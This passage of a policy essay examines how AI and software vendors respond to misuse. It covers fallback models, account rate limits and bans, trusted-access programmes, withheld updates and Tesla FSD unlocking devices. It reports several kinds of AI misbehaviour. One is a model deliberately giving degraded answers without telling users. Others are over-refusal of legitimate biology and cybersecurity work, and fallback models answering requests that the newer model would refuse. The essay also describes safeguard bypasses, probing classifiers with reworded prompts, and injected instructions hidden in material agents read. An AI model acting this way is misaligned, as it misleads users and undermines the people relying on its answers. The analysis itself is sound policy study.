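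The user can also skip the wait by retrying with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. OpenAI promises not to switch models silently through this control, so the account-level consequence is mainly a delay, and accepting a weaker model is optional. This seems a clear improvement for someone whose account OpenAI has flagged by mistake, and it still slows down someone who is testing the limits.

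OpenAI's extra checks end once a temporary period has passed and the user's recent activity no longer looks risky. OpenAI does not fix how long the checks last, and new risky requests can extend the period. Tesla also restarts its strike timer with each new strike, but it publishes the number of days. OpenAI's vagueness makes it harder for misusers to pace their requests to stay just under the limit, but also harder for honest users to know when normal service will return.

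OpenAI may still switch customers to a fallback model, even after approving them for cybersecurity work, according to its troubleshooting guide from November 2026.

### Cutting off one end user or a whole organisation

OpenAI's rule for API customers is harsher than a downgrade, because the company withdraws the model without supplying a substitute. As of late November 2026, the rule applies to API models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. A revocation lasts seven days, though a customer can ask support to restore access sooner.

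The per-user identifiers that determine who loses access matter most to businesses with many users. Suppose a company offers a coding assistant to 5,000 people, and one of them tries to write malware with it. Unless the company sends an identifier with each request, all 5,000 may lose the model for a week. Adding identifiers is easier than explaining such an outage to customers, so the rule gives businesses a strong reason to add them.

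The other 4,999 users unfairly lose access because their supplier did not send identifiers. They have no say in this, and most probably do not know whether the supplier sends any. OpenAI's position is still understandable, because without identifiers it sees only one customer sending a mixture of ordinary and suspicious requests. An AI vendor could reduce the unfairness by warning the supplier first and giving it a day or two to find the user, unless the activity is too dangerous to let continue.

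Identifiers also depend on the business that assigns them, since a careless or complicit business could give a blocked user a new one. OpenAI can still revoke the whole business's access, which gives the business a reason to remove the offender itself.

### Trusted access as the way back

A vendor can seldom tell the purpose of a request from its text alone, so trusted access adds evidence about who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code and may want either to fix them or to attack the system. A verified professional can still misuse a model, but the vendor knows who has trusted access and can revoke it.

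OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval and also covers OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models. In mid-2026 advice about the previous generation of models, OpenAI said a general model with trusted access was enough for most people who defend computer systems. It reserved the more specialised access for authorised offensive work, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems.

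To join as an individual, applicants must verify their identity and have a paid plan. Since October 2026 they have also needed a physical security key to sign in, presumably because a verified account is worth stealing. People under 18 and people in unsupported regions cannot join. If a member removes the key, OpenAI can withdraw approval, and putting the key back does not restore it. The member must verify again and reapply, with no guarantee of success, and support staff cannot override the decision.

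These rules can lead to mistakes. OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue from some individuals after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. It apologised and accepted that it was at fault. People who had already proved their identity had to do so again, and in the meantime they had the same safeguards as everyone else.

Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and had recently expanded both when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Approved organisations can use Mythos, but Opus 5.5 is not yet available through the cybersecurity programme. Anthropic also uses what it calls account trust signals to refine its Opus safeguards. This may spare established customers some false positives without their having to apply, but users who do not know what the signals are cannot improve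 them.

A vendor can also share a powerful model's results without giving access to the model. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, describes Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code with Mythos 5.1. Enterprise customers receive the findings but cannot give Mythos instructions. This may be enough for a defender who mainly needs a list of faults to fix.

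A vendor that knows who its customers are can also withdraw a model more selectively. At the time of the June 2026 shutdown, Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. Mythos 5 came back first, for a set of US organisations that the government approved on 26 June. Fable 5 returned to the public a few days later.

### Who meets the fallback

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. In those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. This is a good result for the average user, but the remaining sessions are concentrated among people who work on the restricted subjects, such as virologists, who may get a fallback several times an hour.

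Independent testers found that the safeguards intervened much more often on difficult work, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long practical tasks, the safeguards intervened on about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions.

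Vals AI's results also show how much a fallback helps users. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused, and 56% when Vals AI counted those refusals as failures.

Some early false positives were absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question got a normal answer a day later.

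Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards. In its own tests, an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. According to paddo, Anthropic expected the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 to block 60% fewer harmless requests. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark, against 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic attributed the gap to an earlier, less precise version of those safeguards. None of the tasks was about cybersecurity; they covered subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs. People who do professional biology still cannot rely on Fable, and Anthropic advises them not to.

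A vendor that wants to know whether a fallback is tolerable should measure how often it triggers for biologists, security staff and other groups with good reason to ask about restricted subjects. These groups are the most affected, and they can learn very little from a single percentage for all sessions.

### When a weaker answer prevents harm

When a classifier correctly flags a malicious request and a weaker or older model answers it, the attacker loses whatever help only the newest model could give. For anything the fallback model can also do, protection depends on that model's own safeguards. The fallback fully prevents the harm only if the model cannot do the dangerous task and its safeguards stop it from giving the lesser help it could.

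The events behind the June withdrawal suggest that an older model can still be capable enough to misuse. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said the government's order gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout the shutdown.

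Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code that showed how to exploit the fault. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result because it was trying to get Fable back on the market, but others could repeat the test on the widely available models it used.

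To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could produce the disputed demonstration, so the fallback barely hinders an attacker at this task unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Judged by this demonstration alone, it inconvenienced honest programmers for very little protection. The government may still have had good reasons to want the gap closed, since a way past the safeguards might later have worked on something worse.

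The case for a fallback is much stronger when the gap between the models is large. In the summary of Fable 5's system card, Anthropic (2026) reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5, with its classifiers on, performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because Opus 4.8 is answering them. Anthropic reports a similar gap in the next generation, where Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. On tasks like these, a working fallback returns the attacker to roughly what was available before the new model came out, so it cannot make anyone safer than they were then.

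Answering with a weaker model can even make some users less safe. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against attacks on AI agents with the normal fallbacks switched on. Some of these attacks hide malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, so the victim is the user. In one test, as paddo reports from the system card, every successful attack came through an answer from the fallback model. The fallback model handled most of the requests, so it would likely have accounted for most of the successes anyway, but Fable answered many requests itself and none of those attacks worked.

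Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. Newer models are often better at hacking than their predecessors, but also better at recognising harmful requests or resisting tricks. A downgrade removes both improvements for the requests that look most dangerous. A vendor that uses an old model as a fallback therefore has to keep testing and improving its safeguards, even if few customers still choose that model. If the older model could and would do the harmful task, a plain refusal is safer than a downgrade.

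Refusal has limits too. If a rival's model can do the same task with weaker safeguards, refusal and fallback do little more than send the user to that model. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating ways around safeguards accounts for such alternatives by giving a low score to any technique that offers nothing beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already provide. Vendors could apply the same test before they add a new category of flagged requests.

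### Telling users or downgrading them silently

Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a restriction that users were not supposed to notice. It applied to work on frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure that trains them. Anthropic's terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and the company worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. Fable answered these requests itself, rather than an Opus model, but gave worse answers than it could have.

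The original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it worked ("steering vectors"), or change its behaviour with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

The policy was public in a 319-page document, but users would not know when it applied to them. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is "categorically misaligned" and said he could no longer trust it in his professional work. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports similar criticism from people who disagree about much else in AI policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser,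 thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

Anthropic backed down the day after the launch and apologised. Flagged requests about AI development would fall back to Opus 4.8 and the user would be notified, as with requests about cybersecurity and biology. This answered Lambert's complaint about secrecy but not Howard's about unequal access. Fable 5.2 still restricts a narrow set of AI development tasks, now with Opus 5 as the fallback.

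Anthropic's explanation of its original choice, reproduced by Willison (2026), is a serious argument for not telling users about a safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. The company believed an invisible one could target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives. After making the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

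Not telling flagged users that they have been switched to a weaker model does make attacks harder. An attacker who is notified of each switch can have a program try thousands of reworded requests and learn which ones trigger it. Otherwise, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is as good as it should be, which is slow, takes expertise, and may be impossible for someone who has never seen the model's best work on the subject.

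A well-funded rival can test for a silent switch to a weaker model by running tasks whose correct results it already knows and comparing the answers with those of other models. Anthropic had announced the restriction in the system card, so any serious competitor knew what to look for. Hiding the switch probably works better against casual misusers than against the large competitors that most worried Anthropic.

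Innocent users are much worse off if they aren't notified. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the request, report the mistake, apply for trusted access or use a different tool. Someone who doesn't may spend days looking for a fault in their own work, or publish a result that depends on a deliberately poor answer. Vendors lose too, because Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on users' reports to find false positives. Without notices, outsiders would have found it almost impossible to check Anthropic's claim of "very few false positives".

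The restriction also harms users outside the 0.03% of traffic it applies to. Once researchers know that some requests get deliberately weakened answers, they have reason to doubt every disappointing answer, including ordinary mistakes, even if none of their own requests triggered the restriction.

Silently substituting an older model would be easier to defend than secretly degrading a newer one, because the older model still answers as well as it can and people know roughly what it can do. But a user who pays for the new model and gets the old one is still being misled, and can't contest the switch any more easily than they could contest the degradation.

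A notice helps only if it reaches the person who relies on the answer. When OpenAI began rerouting GPT-5.3-Codex requests, only a test version of its command-line tool displayed a message, though the model that answered was also identified in records of API requests. OpenAI promised to add the message to its other products within days. Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry, so professional testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done which task. A business that uses the API can see the refusal or the fallback, but its customers may never be told. Attaching the model's name to every answer in machine-readable form would make this information harder to lose.

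A vendor can tell users about a downgrade and still make it harder to probe the classifier. The notice can name the general subject without identifying the phrase that triggered the flag. The vendor can also respond to repeated flags with slower service or an account review, as OpenAI does, so an attacker who tries thousands of versions of a prompt soon attracts attention. These measures make the notice much less useful to attackers, but they cause some trouble for honest specialists whose work triggers many flags.

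Anthropic also charges customers for requests that its classifiers for biology, distillation or AI development block before the model has written anything. The company says this rule is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, but the deterrent is small. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), so 10,000 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would cost $80. Honest customers whom the classifiers flag by mistake also pay. Anthropic limits the charge to the categories with its lowest false positive rates, and does not bill for cybersecurity requests that it blocks before the model starts to answer.

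## Withholding updates and the danger of old versions

When a vendor answers a flagged request with an older hosted model, it still runs that model and can keep improving its safeguards. But when a vendor refuses updates to a device the customer owns, such as a car or a console, the device keeps running the last version it installed, with faults that nobody repairs.

Withholding an update may harm people other than the misuser. Suppose a driver-assistance system sometimes fails to detect cyclists at dusk, and the vendor has a fix. Refusing the fix to drivers who text at the wheel does little harm to those drivers but endangers cyclists. Distracted drivers are the ones who most need working software, because they are unlikely to brake in time when it fails.

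Withholding a pure feature update raises no such problem. If a vendor refuses someone a new parking function, the car stays as safe as it was. But vendors of AI products often cannot separate new features from fixes.

### Why one update often contains both

In ordinary software, a programmer can usually fix one faulty function and send out only that fix, even to people on an old version. A driving system built on a large neural network is harder to patch this way. Training adjusts the same weights for merging, parking and avoiding pedestrians, so an engineer can't extract an improvement in pedestrian handling and ship it alone. The vendor could retrain the old network to remove one fault, but would then have to test it almost as thoroughly as a new release, because retraining can change how the car behaves in other situations.

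Tesla's FSD v14 Lite, a 2026 release for cars with the company's older Hardware 3 computer, is typical. According to CBT News' *Tesla updates FSD in older cars, full self-driving still absent*, it improved merging, parking and pedestrian handling, so a vendor that withheld it as a penalty would withhold all three improvements. Other improvements are hard to classify. According to BASENOR's *Tesla FSD CAN Bus Hack Crackdown* (2026), a post on an accessory seller's blog, a June 2026 release for newer cars was advertised as reacting 20% faster. This does not correct a declared fault, but a car that brakes sooner will presumably hit fewer people.

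Language models have the same problem, as Fable 5.1's fallbacks showed, but some safeguards, such as classifiers, sit outside the main model, so a vendor can update them without changing it. A vendor that may later want to withhold features from misusers should, from the start, put as many safeguards as possible into components it can update separately.

Tesla already delays some updates for some drivers for a short time. McDee (2026), in *Tesla delivers FSD v14 Lite to legacy H3 EVs*, reports that the new version went first to early-access drivers with high safety scores, and to a larger group over the following weeks. Starting with careful drivers makes sense because a new release can have new faults, and an attentive driver is more likely to catch them. But careless drivers then wait longest for the better pedestrian handling. That seems acceptable for a few weeks of testing, but much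 less so for a year.

### Should pirates get security patches?

Economists have studied a similar problem. In *Let the Pirates Patch?*, August and Tunca (2008) ask whether a software vendor should let people with unlicensed copies install security patches. Their model accounts for how inclined consumers are to pirate and how strongly anti-piracy rules are enforced. Patching has a cost, and one user's unpatched copy can endanger others on the network. The vendor can either restrict patches to licensed users or offer them to everyone.

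Withholding patches from pirated copies makes them worse, which gives pirates a reason to pay. August and Tunca find that this restriction is more profitable for the vendor when many consumers are inclined to pirate, or when the security risk is high and enforcement against piracy is weak. If few consumers are inclined to pirate, it is more profitable only when enforcement is strong. If patching is cheap enough, the vendor earns most by letting everyone patch, presumably because most users then install the patches, and a safer network makes the product worth more.

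The best policy for the vendor may not be the best for society. In the model, patching everyone can maximise welfare when enforcement is weak, but restricting patches can be better for society too when enforcement is strong, possibly because few pirates are then left unpatched. August and Tunca also find that a vendor can use patch restrictions as a substitute for investing in security, which can reduce welfare significantly. The vendor has less reason to fix insecurity if it persuades people to pay. This danger applies well beyond piracy.

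That model treats the hacker's effort as fixed. Kannan, Rahman and Tawarmalani (2016), in *Economic and Policy Implications of Restricted Patch Distribution*, let that effort vary, since unpatched copies are easier to attack and therefore more worth attacking. They find that denying patches to pirates can lead to more piracy than giving patches to everyone. Withholding patches makes the legal copy much better than the pirated one, so the vendor may raise the price and sell fewer copies.

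An early version of their model, in *The Countervailing Incentive of Restricted Patch Distribution* (Rahman, Kannan and Tawarmalani, 2006), shows how this happens. The government first chooses its enforcement effort, α, between 0 and 1. The vendor then sets a price and a patch quality, x, also between 0 and 1, and decides whether pirates get the patch. Finally, the hacker chooses an effort, β, which is the probability of finding a vulnerability, while users decide whether to buy or pirate the software. A patched computer is compromised with probability β(1 − x), and an unpatched one with probability β.

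If everyone gets the patch, the hacker's optimal effort is 1 − 2M/(1 − x), where M measures how costly hacking is. If only buyers get it, the optimal effort is 1 − 2M/(1 − x + xs²), where s is the share of users who pirate. Because of the extra term xs², the hacker tries harder when there are more unpatched pirates.

The table applies these equations to invented numbers. Enforcement is weak (α = 0.2), the patch is fairly good (x = 0.75), hacking is cheap (M = 0.1), and the vendor sets the price that earns it the most. A price of 1 is the most any user would pay for a perfectly secure copy.

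| | Everyone gets the patch | Only buyers get the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker's effort | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Chance that a buyer is compromised | 5% | 17% |
| Chance that a pirate is compromised | 5% | 68% |
| Vendor's best price | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Share of users who pirate | 67% | 70% |
| Vendor's revenue per user | 0.03 | 0.08 |

With these numbers, restriction roughly triples the vendor's revenue, even though no pirates start paying. It also more than triples the danger to paying customers, who have the patch but face a hacker with far more reason to attack. Different numbers would give different results, and a vendor could also change the quality of its patches, which the example holds constant.

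The two lines of work reach different conclusions about when restriction is good for society. Rahman and colleagues found that restriction improves welfare when enforcement is weak, whereas August and Tunca found that free patching can be best in that case. Rahman and colleagues also found that with enough enforcement, the vendor does best to patch everyone. Such reversals are common when models make different assumptions about what people can respond to, and they are a good reason not to draw a general rule from either.

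### What carries over to the misuse of AI

The shared danger from unfixed copies carries over best. If a fault lets an outsider hijack an AI agent or a connected car, every unfixed copy makes the attack more worthwhile, as in the later model. A fault in how a car drives involves no hacker, so the added harm grows roughly in line with the number of unfixed cars.

Withholding updates works less well as an incentive against AI misuse than against software piracy. A pirate can end the restriction by buying the software, which is what the vendor wants. An AI misuser has often paid already and must instead change their behavior to regain updates, and the vendor can reward that change only if it can detect it.

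The models also assume that users want the patch, since pirates in them lose value when a hacker breaks in. But a person who has found a way past an AI system's safeguards usually wants to keep the version where it works, so refusing them the fix would help them. Likewise, a driver who has fooled the attention camera would rather not receive a better one. Withholding an update can deter misuse only if the update contains something the misuser values more than the loophole it closes.

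Neither policy in these models allows for mistakes about who is a pirate. Vendors that penalise misuse do make such mistakes, and an innocent owner who loses a safety fix can't get it back by stopping misuse.

### Tesla and the region-unlocking devices

In 2026, Tesla campaigned against devices that unlock FSD in unapproved regions. Its removal of the feature is well documented, but the evidence that it also withheld updates is weak.

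Digital Today reports that South Korea's transport ministry said on 31 March that Tesla Korea had reported a software vulnerability connected with the unlocking as a cybersecurity threat. In early April, owners in Europe and Asia began seeing a message in their cars. The message, quoted by Carscoops, said that the car had detected an unauthorised device and that "some driver assistance functions have been disabled for safety reasons". Owners in Turkey also reported losing FSD. Electrek reports that Tesla emailed owners, telling them they were fully liable for any accident while using a device and reserving the right to refuse warranty repairs whether or not the device had caused the damage.

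The number of owners involved is uncertain. Teslarati reports that more than 100,000 people in China had installed such devices, but that figure counts reported installations, not cars that Tesla disabled. Electrek describes permanent bans in China, whereas *有卖特斯拉 FSD 破解服务被抓了* (2026), a blog post carried by Sina Auto, said in late June that its writer had not yet seen any owner report losing FSD. The post is a weak source that mostly repeats hearsay, so it cannot refute the bans, but it suggests that they affected only a small share of the owners with these devices.

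South Korea has better figures. Authorities there had recorded 85 attempts to activate FSD without authorisation by 28 April, according to The Investor's *Only 2.4% of vehicles eligible, as 85 illegal activation attempts recorded*. Only 4,292 of the country's 180,684 Teslas could legally use FSD then. Those cars were built in America, and a trade agreement exempted them from some Korean safety certification. Most Teslas in Korea come from China and do not qualify.

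Some owners wanted to avoid the cost. Kim Pil-su, a professor of automotive engineering, told The Investor that American-built Teslas cost about 20 million won (roughly $13,600) more than Chinese-built ones, and that FSD adds another 8 to 9 million won. Others had a better grievance. Electrek reported that some owners of Chinese-built cars had paid Tesla over $6,000 for a package they could not use.

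The line between legal and illegal use of FSD was not based on any Korean safety test. *Tesla Korea's 'unverified' FSD under scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Tesla Korea acknowledged in October that FSD had never undergone an official Korean safety evaluation, although about 45,000 American-built cars were using it. Bizhankook reports that this number was far higher than in April partly because Tesla had extended FSD to American-built Model 3 and Model Y cars in July. The unlocked cars were not necessarily safe, since Tesla argued that the unlocking devices could open the car to attackers, and nobody had approved the software for those models. But the owners' offence was running FSD on a car that wasn't allowed to use it, and how much danger this added is unknown.

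Remote removal seems to have had some effect. The ministry said on 23 April that attempts had fallen sharply that month, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Tesla's Unauthorized Full Self-Driving Activation Prompts Investigation Request*. It described the shutdowns as part of Tesla's cybersecurity management for its cars. The ministry had also warned owners at the end of March that unlocking was illegal, so the threat of prosecution may explain some of the fall. Attempts continued on some cars, and the ministry asked the police to investigate. Tesla Korea also sent out software updates to block the devices, but industry officials told The Investor that the measures had limited effect.

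#### The reported loss of updates

On 24 June, BASENOR reported that owners who had used the devices could no longer receive FSD updates. It relied on one post on X by Whole Mars Catalog, whose owner is a prominent promoter of FSD. On 28 August, the same account reported that Tesla was restoring FSD to some owners it had banned. BASENOR's *Tesla Reactivating FSD for Users Banned Over CAN Bus Hacks* (2026) repeats this but warns that it came from a single source, and that the restorations could be a policy, an amnesty or an error. Tesla had not commented publicly on them.

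Both reports may be true, but they are too weak to establish that Tesla used updates as a penalty. They also leave out whether the affected cars missed only new versions of FSD or also fixes for brakes, cameras and other parts, and that difference matters most for safety. Missing only new versions of FSD would have added little risk, because a car without FSD has no use for them, but missing the other fixes would have been dangerous.

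Tesla's own notice is evidence against the claim that it withheld updates. As quoted by Teslarati, the notice told owners that a software update would be available soon, and added, "Once you install the update, some features may be enabled again." Under this arrangement, an owner who refused the update would keep the features disabled. A vendor that wants fewer unsafe cars on the road has good reason to prefer this, and it would make little sense for Tesla to promise such an update in April and withhold it in June. Still, Tesla could have changed its mind or treated repeat offenders differently.

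#### The South Korean prosecutions

Seoul Shinmun's *테슬라 'FSD' 비인가 장치에 불법 제작까지* (2026) reported on 27 October that Seoul police had referred 80 people to prosecutors for unlocking Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) and had seized 21 devices. Some suspects had bought their devices abroad and others had made their own. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers for unlocking restricted full self-driving* adds that suspects had traded tips on hiding the activation from the car's logs.

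Kenney (2026), in *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode*, describes the 80 people as arrested, but a referral means only that the police have passed the case on, which does not require an arrest. The maximum penalty is two years in prison or a fine of 20 million won. That is far more severe than losing a driver-assistance feature, but a court can hear the owner's side.

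The police could also catch owners whom Tesla's checks might miss, because a search could turn up the device even if the owner had hidden the activation logs. However, privacy law limits investigators' access to data from individual cars, according to The Investor.

The owners may still get FSD legally. Tesla applied for a special exemption to offer it more widely in South Korea, and in November the authorities replied that its documents were insufficient for a technical review, according to Shin (2026), in *테슬라 FSD 국내 도입 제동*. If they approve the exemption, demand for the devices should fall much faster than it has under any penalty.

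### Windows, Kaspersky, drones and routers

Other vendors and governments have had to decide whether to leave people without security updates. In 2005, Microsoft chose to keep sending security fixes to copies of Windows that failed its piracy check. Rahman and colleagues give that check as a prominent example of restricted patches, but they overstate the restriction by describing the check as a condition for downloading any update. Microsoft's actual policy, which neither model includes, was to give everyone security fixes but reserve other downloads for paying customers.

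The US government made the opposite choice with Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred it from selling to new American customers starting 20 July, and from sending updates to existing ones after 29 September. Customers could legally keep using the software, but without updates, antivirus software soon fails to recognise new threats.

The department accepted that risk because it considered the updates more dangerous. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer, and the department feared that the Russian government could use Kaspersky to get in. Customers also had about three months to switch to a competing product. When a vendor penalises a misuser, its updates usually aren't a threat to the user, and the user usually can't switch so easily. The owner of a car or console, for example, can't install a rival's software instead.

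American rules on foreign-made drones and routers are closer to Microsoft's approach. The Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, stopped approving most new models of foreign-made drones in December 2025 and of foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026, on national security grounds. Its rules also restrict changes to equipment on its list of security risks, which could have cut off updates to devices that people already owned, so the commission issued temporary waivers to let manufacturers keep sending software updates that protect users.

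### What the law already requires

In the United States, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act limits what a carmaker can withhold. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify owners and remedy it free of charge. The remedy no longer has to be free once a car is more than 15 years past its first sale, but the Act makes no exception for owners who have broken the manufacturer's terms. It covers defects that software can fix as well as mechanical ones. Tesla therefore could not lawfully refuse its rear-camera recall fix to an American owner to punish them for misusing FSD. This would hold even if Tesla threatened to deny the owner warranty repairs, because the duty to remedy a defect does not depend on the warranty.

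The Act protects only against defects that the manufacturer or the regulator has identified. If Tesla improves how FSD handles pedestrians and nobody has declared the old behaviour defective, the improvement is legally an ordinary update, which the company can withhold. A vendor that withheld updates as a penalty would have one more reason to avoid calling a fault a defect, and regulators should watch for this.

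The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products and software, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. During a product's support period, which is normally at least five years, the manufacturer must provide security updates without delay and free of charge. The only exception to free updates is for products tailor-made for a business that has agreed to other terms. Manufacturers must also provide security updates separately from feature updates where technically feasible.

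A console maker that refused security fixes to a banned customer would therefore find it hard to comply, although no court has yet decided such a case. The requirement to separate security fixes from feature updates helps most, because the maker can no longer claim that a fix comes bundled with features the customer has forfeited. But a vendor of a large neural network could argue, sometimes correctly, that separation is not technically feasible.

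The Act leaves large gaps. It concerns cybersecurity, so it does not cover a robot's poor vision unless an attacker can exploit the weakness. It also excludes cars, which have their own approval rules for cybersecurity and software updates. It covers a hosted AI service only when the service is part of a product, for example when a device depends on it to work.

### How much misuse a withheld fix must prevent

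A vendor that could lawfully withhold a fix would still have to ask whether doing so prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a vendor has identified 10,000 misusers, and an update would cut their yearly rate of incidents from a particular fault from 2% to 0.5%. Withholding the update would result in 200 incidents a year instead of 50, an increase of 150.

Suppose these people's misuse separately causes 500 incidents a year. Withholding must then prevent 150 of them, or 30%, to offset the 150 that the missing fix adds. In general, the required reduction is the number of incidents that the missing fix adds divided by the number that misuse causes.

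| Policy | Incidents from the fault | Incidents from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the fix, no penalty | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| Withhold the fix, misuse falls by 10% | 200 | 450 | 650 |
| Withhold the fix, misuse falls by 30% | 200 | 350 | 550 |
| Deliver the fix and disable the feature, misuse falls by 80% | 50 | 100 | 150 |

A 30% fall in misuse is a lot to expect from withholding updates, because the misused feature keeps running. The whole reduction has to come from people who change their behaviour to get updates back, and many will not notice that an update is missing. If misuse caused only 100 incidents a year, withholding updates could not prevent enough harm to offset the harm from old versions, even if it stopped all the misuse.

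The calculation can also be more favourable to withholding. If the threat of losing updates prevented 60 incidents among users whom the vendor never penalised, the penalty would need to prevent only the other 90 among the 10,000 penalised users, which is 18% of their misuse. Shortening the penalty to three months would reduce the added incidents to about 38, but it would also give people less time and less reason to change.

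A vendor should weight incidents by severity as well as count them, because a fault that injures pedestrians is worse than misuse that mostly damages the misuser's own car. It should also account for any innocent people among the 10,000. If it has wrongly flagged 1,000 people, they will suffer or cause 15 of the extra incidents, and deterring them will not reduce misuse because they committed none.

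### Delivering the fix without the feature

The better penalty in most cases is the one in the last row of the table, where the vendor installs the fix and switches off the misused feature. The 80% is an invented figure that allows for some people switching the feature back on. If the fault is in the disabled feature, the fault should also cause fewer incidents, since the faulty code no longer drives the car.

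This works only if the vendor can disable the feature separately. Driver assistance usually allows it, as the return to basic Autopilot shows. It is harder with a general-purpose AI model running on someone's device, because the same model that writes phishing emails also writes ordinary ones. The vendor may be able to remove only the model's access to certain tools or online services.

Another option is to move the misuser back to an older version that lacks the misused ability. To keep that version safe, the vendor must keep fixing it, which in practice means maintaining and testing a second branch of the software. Such a branch can easily fall behind, as it did for Tesla's Hardware 3 cars. According to McDee, nearly 4 million of them had been stuck on FSD v12.6 since early 2025. A vendor that struggles to maintain an old version for millions of ordinary customers is unlikely to do it well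 for a few thousand misusers.

Rolling back makes the most sense when the vendor already maintains the older version for other customers, or when the new release caused the problem. It is a poor choice if the newer version fixed a serious fault, unless the vendor can add that fix to the old one. Attackers can study a published fix to find the fault it repaired, so an old version can become more dangerous after the new one comes out.

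Misusers may refuse a fix even if the vendor never withholds one. The blog post on Sina Auto warned Tesla owners that disconnecting their cars would not keep Tesla from finding their devices, which suggests that some were trying this. An owner who stays offline to avoid a penalty also misses every safety update. Tesla's April notice gave such owners a reason to reconnect, since installing the update might restore some features. A vendor could go further and promise that it will not use safety updates to look for misuse, or that owners can install them at a service centre without losing anything. Either promise would let some misusers escape a penalty, but their cars would have the fix.

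## Closing accounts and keeping banned users out

Someone whose account on a hosted AI service is closed can't keep using an old, unpatched version, but they can often open another account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Some people probably lost several accounts, and others will have come back under new ones, so this figure isn't the number of people who lost access to Claude.

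A suspension suits users who may behave differently once it ends. Termination makes more sense when no improvement over a few weeks would persuade the vendor to take the user back. A single act, such as using a chatbot to plan an attack, can be enough. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist violence. Termination also suits accounts that were fraudulent from the start, such as those opened with stolen credit cards, because a suspension would only delay the fraud.

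Repeated minor violations are a harder case. They can justify a ban, but a vendor that has not tried a suspension first cannot know whether a milder penalty would have worked.

### What a ban has to include

To ban a customer, the vendor has to disable the login, revoke any API keys and end any open sessions. API keys are long passwords that let a customer's software use the model, so a banned customer whose key still works can keep using the model. If a thief has been using an honest customer's key, the vendor should cancel that key and issue a new one rather than ban the customer.

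OpenAI says a ban may also include closing the user's other accounts and taking steps to detect and stop new ones. It helps to look for linked accounts before closing any, because the first closure warns the user, who may then abandon the others or change whatever connects them.

A vendor must keep some data about banned users to recognise them if they return. This conflicts with letting them delete their data, as Anthropic does for banned consumers. A reasonable compromise is to keep a scrambled version of the user's email address, phone number or card number, which the vendor can compare with the details of new accounts without keeping the conversations. The vendor may also need to keep the conversations of users it bans for planning violence, because the police may ask for them.

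The vendor must also decide whether to tell anyone else about a ban. Most bans concern only the vendor and the user, but occasionally the behavior that led to the ban is evidence that someone is in danger, and closing the account does not remove that danger.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

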